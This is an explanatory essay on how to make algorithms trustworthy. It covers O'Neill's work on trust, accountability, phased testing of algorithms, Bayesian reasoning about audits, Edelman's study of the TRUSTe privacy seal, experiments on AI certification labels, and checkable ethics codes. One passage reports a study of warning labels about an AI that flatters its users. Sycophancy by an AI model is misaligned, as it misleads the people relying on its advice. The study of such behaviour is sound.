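# Making algorithms trustworthy: how to set up and judge codes, audits, certification and ethics boards

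## Why trustworthiness comes before trust

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn information into a result, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or a ranking of job applicants. Hospitals, banks and employers rely on these results, but the people affected can seldom check them. Often the hospital or bank cannot check them either, because it bought the program from another company. Organisations that build or use algorithms therefore ask others to trust them, and in support they may offer a published code of principles, an auditor's report, a certificate or an ethics board that reviews their decisions.

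Trust here means one party's willingness to rely on another's claims or commitments. Trustworthiness means being honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone trusts you. A successful fraudster wins people's trust without being trustworthy, and a nervous patient may not trust a good surgeon.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has done the most to bring the distinction between trust and trustworthiness into public debate. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) observed that everyone seemed to agree that more accountability and transparency would cure a supposed "crisis of trust", and asked whether this cure was working. Her doubts developed into an argument about what institutions should aim for, which others have since applied to algorithms.

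### O'Neill's argument

People give an organisation their trust or withhold it. The organisation can change its conduct and show them evidence about it, but it cannot produce their trust directly. "You can't rebuild what other people gave you," as O'Neill put it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament.

More trust is not always better. Bernard Madoff stole billions of dollars from investors who trusted him. Some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles. O'Neill uses both cases in her 2009 Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, to show that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only when it is well placed, and that mistrust can also be badly placed. She concludes that a form of audit is not worth having if it encourages people to trust the untrustworthy.

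O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) write in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a briefing for a business audience, that placing trust well requires evidence of honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability in being honest and competent. The evidence has to concern the matter at hand. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach the youngest class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. She would not ask some of her honest and competent friends to post a letter, because they forget.

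In daily life people gather evidence of trustworthiness by dealing with someone repeatedly. They cannot do this with a distant company whose work they do not understand. The untrustworthy also have to hide what they are, because a fraud that can be detected fails. Other people's trust is no substitute for evidence. O'Neill gives the example of an advertisement that says 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and replies that they "jolly well can". People therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Someone who knows little about computers can still look at the specification, the brand and the guarantee before buying one, and an audit is a more elaborate aid of the same sort.

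An institution that wants trust should be trustworthy and give outsiders evidence of it that they can use. O'Neill's simplest example is the shop where she buys socks. She trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her by taking socks back without questions. Socks are an easier case than medical software because the customer can tell at home whether they fit. A patient may never learn that a program missed a tumour, and a refund would not repair the harm. But in both cases, evidence counts for more when the party offering it stands to lose if it turns out to be false.

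Publishing a great deal of information does not meet the requirement. Most readers cannot find, follow or assess much of what institutions disclose, and O'Neill thinks large amounts of unsorted material may make them more uncertain. A company could post all of a program's code online and leave its customers no better informed.

### Accountability, and two tests for it

Most arrangements for supplying indirect evidence are called accountability, a word people use loosely. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament, a journalist or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

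Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences separates giving an account from handing over information with no commitment. Public embarrassment and rewards count as well as fines, and the forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. Transparency alone falls short of accountability because nobody in particular has to look at what an organisation discloses. A voluntary audit can qualify, since Bovens allows for obligations that actors take on themselves, though such an obligation is weak if the actor can drop it at will. Bovens later noted, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, that people also use the word as praise, to describe a virtue. When a company calls itself accountable, readers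 can test the claim by asking who can question the company and what happens if its answers are bad.

O'Neill asks of any such system whether it makes conduct more trustworthy and whether it helps outsiders to place and refuse trust well. Financial audit arguably does both, because managers fear the consequences if the auditor qualifies their accounts, and investors can avoid a company that lacks a clean report.

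A doctor who gives a patient a long consent form may be trustworthy, and the form may protect the hospital from a lawsuit, but a patient who cannot understand it learns nothing about whether to trust the doctor. School league tables are easy to read, but a table that counts exam passes treats passes in all subjects as equal, which few people believe they are. League tables also change what schools do. If one exam board sets an easier paper, a school has a reason to choose it even if the syllabus is worse. Similarly, a hospital judged on its waiting lists has a reason to favour the operations that shorten them fastest. O'Neill argues that officials choose indicators that are easy to measure, and that staff respond to them because their funding depends on it.

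Box-ticking can fail both tests. A midwife told O'Neill that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. Filling in forms takes time away from the patient, and an outsider can learn little from a completed form except that someone filled it in.

O'Neill proposes what she calls intelligent accountability. People who must answer for their work give an account of it, including its failures, to assessors who have the time and experience to judge it and who report their independent judgement. The public then doesn't have to examine the raw material, but must decide whether to trust the assessors. Dwork and Minow argue in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* that external review of AI will not promote trust if people do not trust the reviewers. O'Neill concedes that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. The value of a favourable verdict depends partly on how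 often a bad system would also have received one.

### Has accountability lowered trust?

In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill also said that governments had spent twenty or thirty years raising standards of accountability to improve trustworthiness and thereby trust, and that the result had been declining trust. In any other field, she said, people would suspect they had the wrong remedy.

The figures do not support so general a decline. The polling company Ipsos has asked British adults since 1983 whether they trust various professions to tell the truth. According to Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), the share who trust civil servants rose from 25% in 1983 to 52% in 2025. Scientists gained 18 points from 1997 and professors 12 points from 1993. The clergy lost 30 points after 1983, the police 10 and politicians 9. Civil servants and professors worked under the new targets and assessments that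 O'Neill describes, and the clergy largely did not, so the pattern across professions is nearly the reverse of what her warning would predict. The timing is awkward for it too. Government ministers reached the highest score in their whole series, 25%, in 2008, a few months before the lecture. (Ipsos moved from face-to-face to telephone interviews in 2020, so small differences across that year mean little.)

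*A Crisis of Political Trust?*, by Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, pooled 3,377 surveys from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. In the democracies it covered, trust in representative institutions such as parliaments and parties had generally fallen in recent decades, while trust in the civil service, the courts and the police had held steady or risen. In Philip Cowley's summary of the British results, trust in government fell, trust in Westminster was "borderline" and trust in parties looked basically unchanged. In the United States, Gallup found that Americans' ratings of the ethics of different occupations had stalled at a low point.

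O'Neill has not been consistent on this. In 2002 she doubted there was good evidence that people were trusting less, and in 2017 she said that trust, as measured by polls, had changed little in recent years. Even if trust had clearly declined, the cause would be uncertain, since scandals could both lower trust and prompt audits.

O'Neill also has a deeper reason for caution about these numbers. A poll about "journalists" or "bankers" measures a general attitude, whereas a sensible person would first ask which banker, and trusted to do what. Adworld's *Influencers, Politicians and AI Rank Lowest in Ipsos B&A Trust Index* (2025) puts Irish trust in "artificial intelligence" at 29%, but that term covers both a spam filter and a program that reads X-rays. People may also say one thing and do another. Vis (2016), who applied O'Neill's distinction to the debate on algorithms, pointed out that Facebook's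 users rated it very low as a brand they could trust and still used it every day. As both Vis and O'Neill recognise, continued use is weak evidence of trust when there is no good alternative. But if polls are a poor guide to trust, they are not enough to support O'Neill's warning.

O'Neill's particular cases still hold despite this. Choosing an easier exam to improve a ranking is a failure of accountability, whatever the national mood. She suggested that research on whether a given system of accountability produces trustworthy performance would settle more, but added that it is much harder to do than a survey.

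### What an algorithm claims, and what others claim for it

In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, a lecture to a machine-learning conference, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018) worked out what such evidence might look like for algorithms. He adopted O'Neill's advice that organisations should try to demonstrate trustworthiness, and asked which claims have to be trustworthy. He distinguished claims made by an algorithm from claims people make about it.

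One of his examples is GLADYS, a program that interviewed patients about stomach pain and added up points for and against a peptic ulcer. The points measure odds on a logarithmic scale, where zero means even odds. One patient started at −8, because about 30% of such patients have an ulcer. Smoking, relief after eating and other findings added 28 points, while a history of less than a year and two other findings subtracted 12. The total of 8 corresponds to a probability of 68%. The statement that this patient has a 68% chance of an ulcer is a claim by the algorithm, whereas a claim about the algorithm would be that roughly 68 in every hundred patients given that figure do have an ulcer. A doctor has little reason to act on the first claim without good grounds for the second. Even then, the doctor needs to know whether this patient resembles those the developers used to build and test the program.

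Claims about an algorithm usually come from its developers and sellers, who have a stake in whether people believe them. In *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, Spiegelhalter (2020) proposes testing such claims in four phases, modelled on drug trials.

| Phase | For a drug | For an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety in a first group of people | Digital testing: performance on stored cases |
| 2 | Early estimates of effect in selected patients | Laboratory testing: comparison with human experts, trials with users |
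| 3 | Randomised trial against existing treatment | Field testing: controlled trial of its impact |
| 4 | Watching for long-term side effects after sale | Routine use: monitoring for problems |

Most published claims of accuracy come from digital testing and can be less reliable than they look. Spiegelhalter had several methods predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, using a file of 1,309 passengers. He fitted each method on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. A simple decision tree did best, at 80.6% correct, against 79.4% for a neural network and 63.9% for a baseline that gave every passenger the same 39% chance of survival. He then resampled the test cases thousands of times and ranked the methods on each resample. The tree had only a 63% probability of really being the best.

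Laboratory testing uses human judges, who disagree. In the 1970s, experts who assessed Mycin, an early medical program, found more than 30% of its answers unacceptable, and more than 30% of the clinicians' answers too. In 2018 the company Babylon published a comparison of its diagnostic system with doctors. Critics replied in the *Lancet* that the company had used selected cases, that one weak doctor had influenced the result, and that the company had done no statistical testing.

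### The program that was wrong a third of the time

Spiegelhalter's example of field testing is a trial of a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. Over 29 months, the researchers randomly assigned 40 junior doctors in emergency departments to four groups. Twelve worked as usual. Twelve had to fill in a structured form and commit to an initial diagnosis. Eight had the form and the computer, and another eight had both plus feedback on their performance. More than 5,000 patients took part.

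The program was bad by ordinary standards. It was clumsy to use and right in only 64% of cases. It was right less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis, but 82% of the time when it diagnosed "non-specific" pain, meaning pain with no identifiable disease behind it. Doctors used the program in about half the cases and often did not get its answer in time. It very rarely corrected a wrong initial diagnosis. Yet hospital admissions and surgery fell by more than 45% among patients with non-specific pain.

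The forms seem to account for much of this. Junior doctors who had to write down a diagnosis recognised non-specific pain more often, so they sent fewer of these patients to a ward, where some would have had an operation. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, had already reached a similar conclusion from a review of earlier studies. The computer was less accurate than clinicians, but care improved when it was introduced, largely because of structured data collection and, to some extent, feedback to the doctors. Sutton advised researchers to work on data collection and feedback and leave the computer aside.

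Accuracy and impact are different claims and need different evidence. Someone who judged the program on stored cases alone would have rejected it and missed the improvement in care. The fall in surgery alone might have persuaded someone to buy it for diagnostic skill it did not have. A randomised trial with a forms-only group can separate the program's effect from that of the paperwork around it, which in this case produced the improvement. The trial also has to follow up the patients sent home, because a fall in operations is a benefit only if they did not need one.

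Good results in one place may not last in another. In 1987 seven health districts in the north-west of England introduced a computer system for diagnosing abdominal pain, after favourable reports from elsewhere. Twelve months later only two still used it in routine care, according to *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993). Spiegelhalter adds a monitoring phase because a trial tests a system only at a particular time and place.

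### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Some philosophers would object to the phrase "trustworthy algorithm". Philosophers disagree about what trust is and how it differs from reliance, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* shows. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that something can be trustworthy only if it is capable of goodwill or can be held responsible for what it does. On this view, a program meets neither condition, so it can at most be reliable, and calling it trustworthy treats it as a person.

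Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp took the other side in 2023. On their account, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its function. A knife, for example, is supposed to cut. But some systems perform their function very well at the expense of the people who rely on them. A recommender system that exists to keep people watching may do so by feeding a compulsion, and a credit-scoring program can be accurate overall while misjudging a small minority, at little cost to the lender. One possible fix is to derive a system's obligations from the role it fills, so that a program that takes over part of a doctor's work would also take on some of a doctor's obligations to patients.

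The dispute over whether a program can be trustworthy matters less than one might expect for anyone setting up or judging an audit or a code. A program cannot explain itself to a forum in Bovens's sense or suffer the consequences, but the people and companies who build, sell and use it can. Honesty applies to their claims about the program. For the program's output, the practical questions are how accurate it is, on which cases, and with what effect.

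### What each mechanism examines

The four mechanisms that organisations most often offer as evidence of trustworthiness concern different things. Suppose a hospital is choosing a diagnostic program. The seller has a code, a written set of principles or commitments that it says it will follow. This code is a promise, and the hospital can ask whether it is specific enough for anyone to tell if the seller breaks it. An audit provides more direct evidence, because an auditor assesses the program, or the conduct of the company behind it, against stated criteria.

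In certification, a certifying body formally states that a person, organisation or product meets a standard. The hospital then relies on the certificate without seeing the assessment, perhaps years after it took place. An ethics board is a standing group that reviews an organisation's decisions about its technology on ethical grounds. If the seller wants to offer the same program to insurers, who would use it to set premiums, the board would review that decision, because selling it to them could be wrong even if the program passed every test of accuracy.

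## When a seal, a signature or a clean report counts as evidence

A hospital choosing a diagnostic program can use simple arithmetic to work out how much a certificate, an auditor's signature or a clean report should reassure it. It needs to know what share of programs are sound to begin with, and how often the assessor passes sound programs and unsound ones.

### A strict auditor and a lax one

Suppose that 80% of the diagnostic programs on sale are sound, meaning they meet the audit's criteria, and that an auditor passes 95% of the sound programs and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 760 of the 800 sound ones pass, as do 40 of the 200 unsound ones. Of the 800 programs that pass, 760 are sound, so a pass raises the hospital's confidence in a program from 80% to 95%.

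A lax auditor might pass 80% of the unsound programs, or 160 of them. Sound programs would then make up 760 of the 920 passes, or about 83%, which is only slightly above the hospital's 80% confidence before the audit. If the auditor passed 95% of the unsound programs, the same rate as for sound ones, a pass would leave that confidence at exactly 80%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. With P(A | B) standing for the probability of A given B:

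P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) × P(sound) / [P(pass | sound) × P(sound) + P(pass | unsound) × P(unsound)]

It follows that a pass raises confidence only if P(pass | sound) is greater than P(pass | unsound). The ratio between them determines by how much. For the strict auditor it is 95 to 20, or 4.75, and multiplying the starting odds of 4 to 1 by 4.75 gives 19 to 1, which is 95%. For the lax auditor the ratio is only 1.19. (The points that GLADYS added up for each symptom were ratios of this kind on a logarithmic scale.)

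A false pass is a favourable verdict on a system that does not meet the criteria. People easily confuse the share of unsound programs that pass with the share of passes that are false. The strict auditor passes 20% of unsound programs, yet only 5% of its passes are false, because most of the programs were sound. In a market where only 30% of programs were sound, an equally accurate auditor would be right in only 67% of its passes. So if a certifier boasts that nearly all its certified products turned out fine, the reason may just be that most products in its market are sound.

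### When the worst applicants are the keenest

These figures assume that the auditor examines every program. In practice, sellers often choose whether to apply, and a seller with something to hide may want a seal more than an honest one does. If all the unsound sellers apply to the lax auditor but only half of the sound ones do, 380 sound programs and 160 unsound ones pass. Then 70% of the programs with a pass are sound, compared with 91% of those without, and the hospital would do better to choose a program without the seal. Economists call this adverse selection: the people most likely to sign up are those who know something bad about themselves that the other side can't see, as when bad drivers want more car insurance.

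The economist Benjamin Edelman found this pattern in real seals. In the early 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from one of two private certifiers, TRUSTe or BBBOnLine. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Edelman reasoned that a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. This is the condition from Bayes' rule with "has the seal" in place of "passes", so it depends on both which sites apply and which ones the certifier accepts. An equivalent test is whether trustworthy sites make up a larger share of the certified sites than of the uncertified ones. If *a* trustworthy sites have the seal and *b* do not, and *c* untrustworthy sites have it and *d* do not, both tests amount to checking whether *ad* is greater than *bc*.

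To run the test, Edelman needed to know which sites were untrustworthy, which customers and certifiers largely could not see. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that sent automated visitors to websites. It entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It installed the programs on offer, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. It also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His sample was roughly the half-million most popular sites among customers of a large American internet provider.

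| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, a ratio of about 0.45. That ratio would have to be above 1 for the seal to count as evidence that a site was trustworthy.

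Sites that take registrations or offer downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a static page, and they may also be more likely to buy a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis on those sites alone. The association with TRUSTe's seal was weaker but still negative and statistically significant. It also held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

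BBBOnLine did better, though the evidence is thin. At the general rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy. Three were, and the difference could be due to chance. Edelman writes that the good result also holds among sites with forms or downloads, but his table shows a negative estimate for them, which is also not statistically significant. It is safest to conclude only that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. The extra work was slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 certificates, and it closed the privacy programme to newcomers before the paper came out.

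### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman had posted a first version of the study in 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion. TRUSTe wrote that, on average, 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor potentially useful but not an authority on privacy, and said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

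TRUSTe's 12% refusal rate is weaker evidence than it seems. In the example above, the strict auditor refuses 20% of programs and the lax one 8%, but a certifier could also reach 12% by drawing lots. The rate doesn't show whether the refused applicants were the bad ones, which is what matters. A policy of erring towards a favourable rating makes false passes more likely.

TRUSTe had a better point about the measure, which was that its privacy seal rules didn't limit how much email a site sent or what software it offered, so some of the 50 bad sites may have met them. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that no informed consumer would want to deal with such sites. One of them, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and one email address given to it received 485 messages a week. Another, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known to install itself without consent. TRUSTe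 replied that both had left the programme, but Maxmoolah had held its certificate for more than 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight. Both sides can be right, because a seal can accurately show that a site meets its criteria and still mislead customers who have never read them.

Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe under its reply, said that Edelman's job was to weed out the bad guys and TRUSTe's was to make companies change. A certifier that admits bad companies to reform them might pass O'Neill's first test by improving their conduct. But until the reform works, it fails the second test because it directs customers to bad sites. Edelman had no record of how the same sites behaved before and after certification, so his data cannot show whether they improved.

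TRUSTe's enforcement record gives little reason to trust its seal. Edelman counted 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none required a member to change anything. By one report, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe pointed to its public expulsion of Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued, but it had cleared the company after complaints in 2004. The US Federal Trade Commission eventually fined TRUSTe $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites show the seal without an adequate check (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, *Why so skeptical?*, 2024).

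### How an uninformative seal survives

Edelman offers two reasons why a seal like this survived, although in theory customers should have noticed that it meant nothing and websites should have stopped paying fees of up to $7,999 a year. Some customers learn slowly, and judge a seal by the companies that carried it in the past. TRUSTe's founders were reputable companies that hoped to head off regulation, and less reputable members could later benefit from the founders' reputation. Other customers may never learn, and if there are enough of them, the seal remains worth its fee indefinitely.

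If slow learning is part of the explanation, the quality of members should fall over time, and it did. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the table covers only the 924 members among the provider's popular sites.) Edelman had no data on sites' earlier behavior and judged past members by their present conduct, so a site that became untrustworthy in 2005 counts as untrustworthy from the day it joined.

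Companies can find out whether a seal increases sales by showing it to a random half of their visitors and comparing the two groups. Hundreds of companies renewed with TRUSTe year after year, which suggests that customers were responding to the seal.

### Labels with nothing behind them

Psychologists have since tested whether people respond in the same way to labels on AI. In an early experiment, reported in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to rate AI systems described in short scenarios, then to rate them again on the understanding that the systems had earned a "Digital Trust Label". On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses such as music recommendations. The effects on trust and willingness to use the systems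 were small to medium, at 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations. The same people gave both ratings and there was no comparison group, so some may have raised their scores because they could see that the label was meant to increase trust.

Later work deals with that problem by showing the label to only some participants. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with invented systems such as MyJob, which screens job applicants. The first two, with 128 and 232 volunteers, found large effects. In the third, with 846 people chosen to resemble the British population, trust in a system's competence averaged 5.06 out of 7 with a label and 4.27 without, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. It made no difference whether the program screened job applicants or chose songs. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted a second, unlabelled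 one less (3.92) than people who had seen no label did (4.21). However, the experimenters told them that the second system had no certificate, which a real seller would be unlikely to do.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light that supposedly summed up how well each product met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants did not know that she had assigned the lights at random, with no assessment or thresholds behind them. Trust, acceptance and intention to use the products all rose from red to green. Participants rated products with no light about the same as those with a yellow one. Those with the highest AI literacy tended to follow the lights more closely.

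Other experiments have found almost no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser. One group was offered a program with no further information about it. A second was offered a program certified by TÜV, a German testing body well known for inspecting cars. A third was offered a program with a formal proof, meaning a mathematical demonstration that it would respect the client's wishes about risk whatever the client entered. A fourth group had a human adviser. Trust in the three programs averaged 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, and which program people were offered accounted for 0.3% of the variation in trust. The average sums invested ranged from about €52,000 to €56,000, a difference that could also be due to chance.

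The participants then learned that their adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year, and this changed their trust substantially. Their response was nearly the opposite of what Bayes' rule recommends, which is to give the proof much more weight than the returns. A program that ignored its clients' wishes could not have a valid proof that it respected them, but a good adviser can easily lose money in a bad market.

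The wording may explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. De Almeida's participants read that a panel of experts had verified the product, while Tausch and colleagues told theirs that TÜV's certificate did not ensure that the program worked correctly. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the products and participants differed too. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

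A label can also backfire. In *Certified But Imperfect* (2026), a study of 644 people by Wischnewski and colleagues, a certificate at first made people more trusting and less vigilant, but the effect faded as they used the system. If a certified system proved unreliable, it lost more trust than an uncertified one, because people had expected more of it. An honest company can also damage itself by choosing a bad certifier. In an experiment with 757 people, Lins and colleagues found that customers suspected a company of trying to manipulate them when its seal looked unreliable or the seal's issuer lacked credibility.

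Most of these experiments measured only what people said. The 2026 study *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested the opposite kind of label, a warning that an AI flatters its users, on 2,610 people dealing with such an AI. The warnings lowered stated trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and had limited effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people.

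De Almeida and colleagues conclude that labels communicate trustworthiness effectively, but their study measured persuasion, because MyJob does not exist and had no trustworthiness to communicate. Someone who reads that experts have checked a product may reasonably think better of it, assuming the experts would have rejected a bad one. But when customers assume this, a seller gains as much from a lax certifier as from a strict one, and the lax one is less likely to refuse. An honest seller without a label may meanwhile lose customers' trust to labelled competitors and feel obliged to buy a label too.

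### What to ask of a seal

Hardly any buyer can calculate a certifier's rate of false passes, but its refusals offer some evidence. The percentage of applicants refused is not much use on its own, as TRUSTe's 12% shows. It is more useful to ask what the refused applicants had done wrong and whether anyone has checked the certifier's verdicts against an independent measure, as Edelman did.

It also helps to know who has lost the seal and how the certifier learned of the problem. The proof of violations by TRUSTe's members came from outside complaints, not from TRUSTe. A certifier that waits for complaints will miss faults that customers cannot see, which include most faults in a diagnostic program. Software also changes after the assessment. The Swiss label that Scharowski and colleagues used lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

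A certifier that is paid only when it approves has a reason to be lenient. TRUSTe, for example, collected a fee for each site it certified and nothing for those it refused. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make reports more accurate. But payment doesn't fully explain how reliable a certifier is, since BBBOnLine charged the sites it certified almost as much as TRUSTe did. A buyer should also ask what the certifier stands to lose by being wrong. TRUSTe had made itself much less vulnerable than O'Neill's sock shop, because its terms and conditions forbade users to rely on its certifications.

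Finally, the buyer needs to know what the certifier checked. The Swiss label rests on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, yet only 55% of those surveyed thought it addressed their concerns about AI. Of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, two said that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. One wanted to know how often the AI gave the right answer, which the label did not cover. Current AI certificates, some of which cover a company's management procedures, can have the same gap. A hospital offered such a certificate with a diagnostic program should ask whether anyone measured how many tumours the program misses.

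## Writing principles and codes that can be checked

An unfair company can sign a code that says "we treat applicants fairly" as easily as a fair one, because nobody could prove that either had broken it. The signature is therefore no better evidence of fairness than a pass from a lax auditor. Signing a code is evidence of good conduct only if a company that breaks it runs a real risk that someone will notice and prove it.

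Many AI codes consist largely of sentences like that one. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles from companies, governments and other bodies in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, most of them only a few years old. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also used the same words differently. In some, fairness mainly meant removing bias from data, while in others it meant that people should be able to appeal against a decision. Two organisations could therefore endorse the same principle and have quite different obligations to an applicant.

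### Rewriting "we treat applicants fairly"

Suppose a company uses a program to choose which job applicants to interview. The table turns the company's promise of fairness into a seven-part commitment, with each part closing a loophole.

| Part | Commitment | Loophole without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The head of recruitment | Nobody in particular is responsible |
| What they do | Calculates the share of female and of male applicants the program shortlists, counting everyone who applied | The company chooses which applicants to count |
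| Threshold | The lower share must be at least 80% of the higher | The company decides afterwards what was fair |
| Date | Publishes both shares within 30 days of the end of each quarter | The figures are always on their way |
| Evidence kept | Applications, scores, shortlists and the version of the program, for three years | The records have gone by the time anyone asks |
| Who checks | An outside auditor recalculates the figures from the records every year and publishes the result | The company marks its own work |
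| After a breach | The company stops using the program within five working days, and staff review every application it rejected that quarter | A breach costs nothing |

If 1,000 men and 800 women apply in a quarter, and the program shortlists 200 men and 120 women, it has shortlisted 20% of the men and 15% of the women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the company has broken its commitment to keep the ratio at 80% or above. It would have needed to shortlist at least 128 women. The 80% threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, which generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

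The rule needs a minimum number of applicants. If ten men and ten women apply and the program shortlists five men and three women, the women's shortlisting rate is 60% of the men's, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. The company could pool applicants from several quarters until it has enough to compare.

Choosing the threshold also means choosing a definition of fairness. Suppose the job legally requires a licence that half of the male applicants hold but only 30% of the female applicants do. If a program shortlisted the same proportion of licence-holders from each group, women would be shortlisted at 60% of the rate for men. This would break the commitment, though many people would call it fair. The company could compare only licence-holders, but it should say so in advance and explain why the job needs the licence. The vague sentence is appealing partly because the company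 can avoid having to defend a definition of fairness.

A precise target can also distort behaviour, as in O'Neill's example of schools choosing easier exams. The company could reach 80% by interviewing women it never intended to hire. Publishing the shares of men and women hired alongside the shares shortlisted would expose this.

A numerical promise is of little use if outsiders can't see the evidence needed to check it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI had published no record of how it divided its computing power, so outsiders had to rely on leaks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a promise that was easier to check. In February 2025 it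 published a draft safety policy and said that a revised version would follow within three months. Outsiders could see in May that it had missed the deadline.

### Why principles may work better in medicine

The principles in AI codes resemble those of medical ethics, which asks doctors to respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and act justly. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance is misleading because AI development lacked four things that let medicine apply its principles. Medicine has common aims and duties to patients, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

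Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of restoring the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to act in the patient's interests. A developer of hiring software works for a company that sells to employers, and owes applicants no comparable duty. The duty probably matters more than the shared aim, since lawyers on opposite sides of a case have no common aim but each still owes loyalty to a client. Some AI companies have taken a small step towards a wider duty through their legal form. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that balance, so applicants and patients cannot enforce it.

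The argument from professional history is weaker. The American Medical Association adopted a code in 1847, and doctors have argued over hard cases ever since, but the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, has had ethical guidelines since 1966. Medicine's long tradition also did not protect the hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, whom doctors of the US Public Health Service observed from 1932 to 1972 while withholding treatment. Patients needed rules that someone would enforce, and after the scandal Congress passed a law in 1974 that led to compulsory ethical review of research on people.

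Hospitals translate principles into practice through ethics committees, consent procedures and guidance on particular kinds of case. Developers had few such methods in 2019. They now have more, including a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST and an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, both published in 2023. This difference has probably narrowed more than the others Mittelstadt describes, although publishing a method does not prove that it works. Medicine's methods do not always work either, as O'Neill's example of the incomprehensible consent form shows.

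The gap in accountability remains wide. A doctor who seriously breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise, and an injured patient can sue. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but that person can be back at the same desk the next morning. Legislators have since made companies answerable for some of what their AI does, but seldom individual developers. (Mittelstadt suggested licensing those who work on high-risk systems.)

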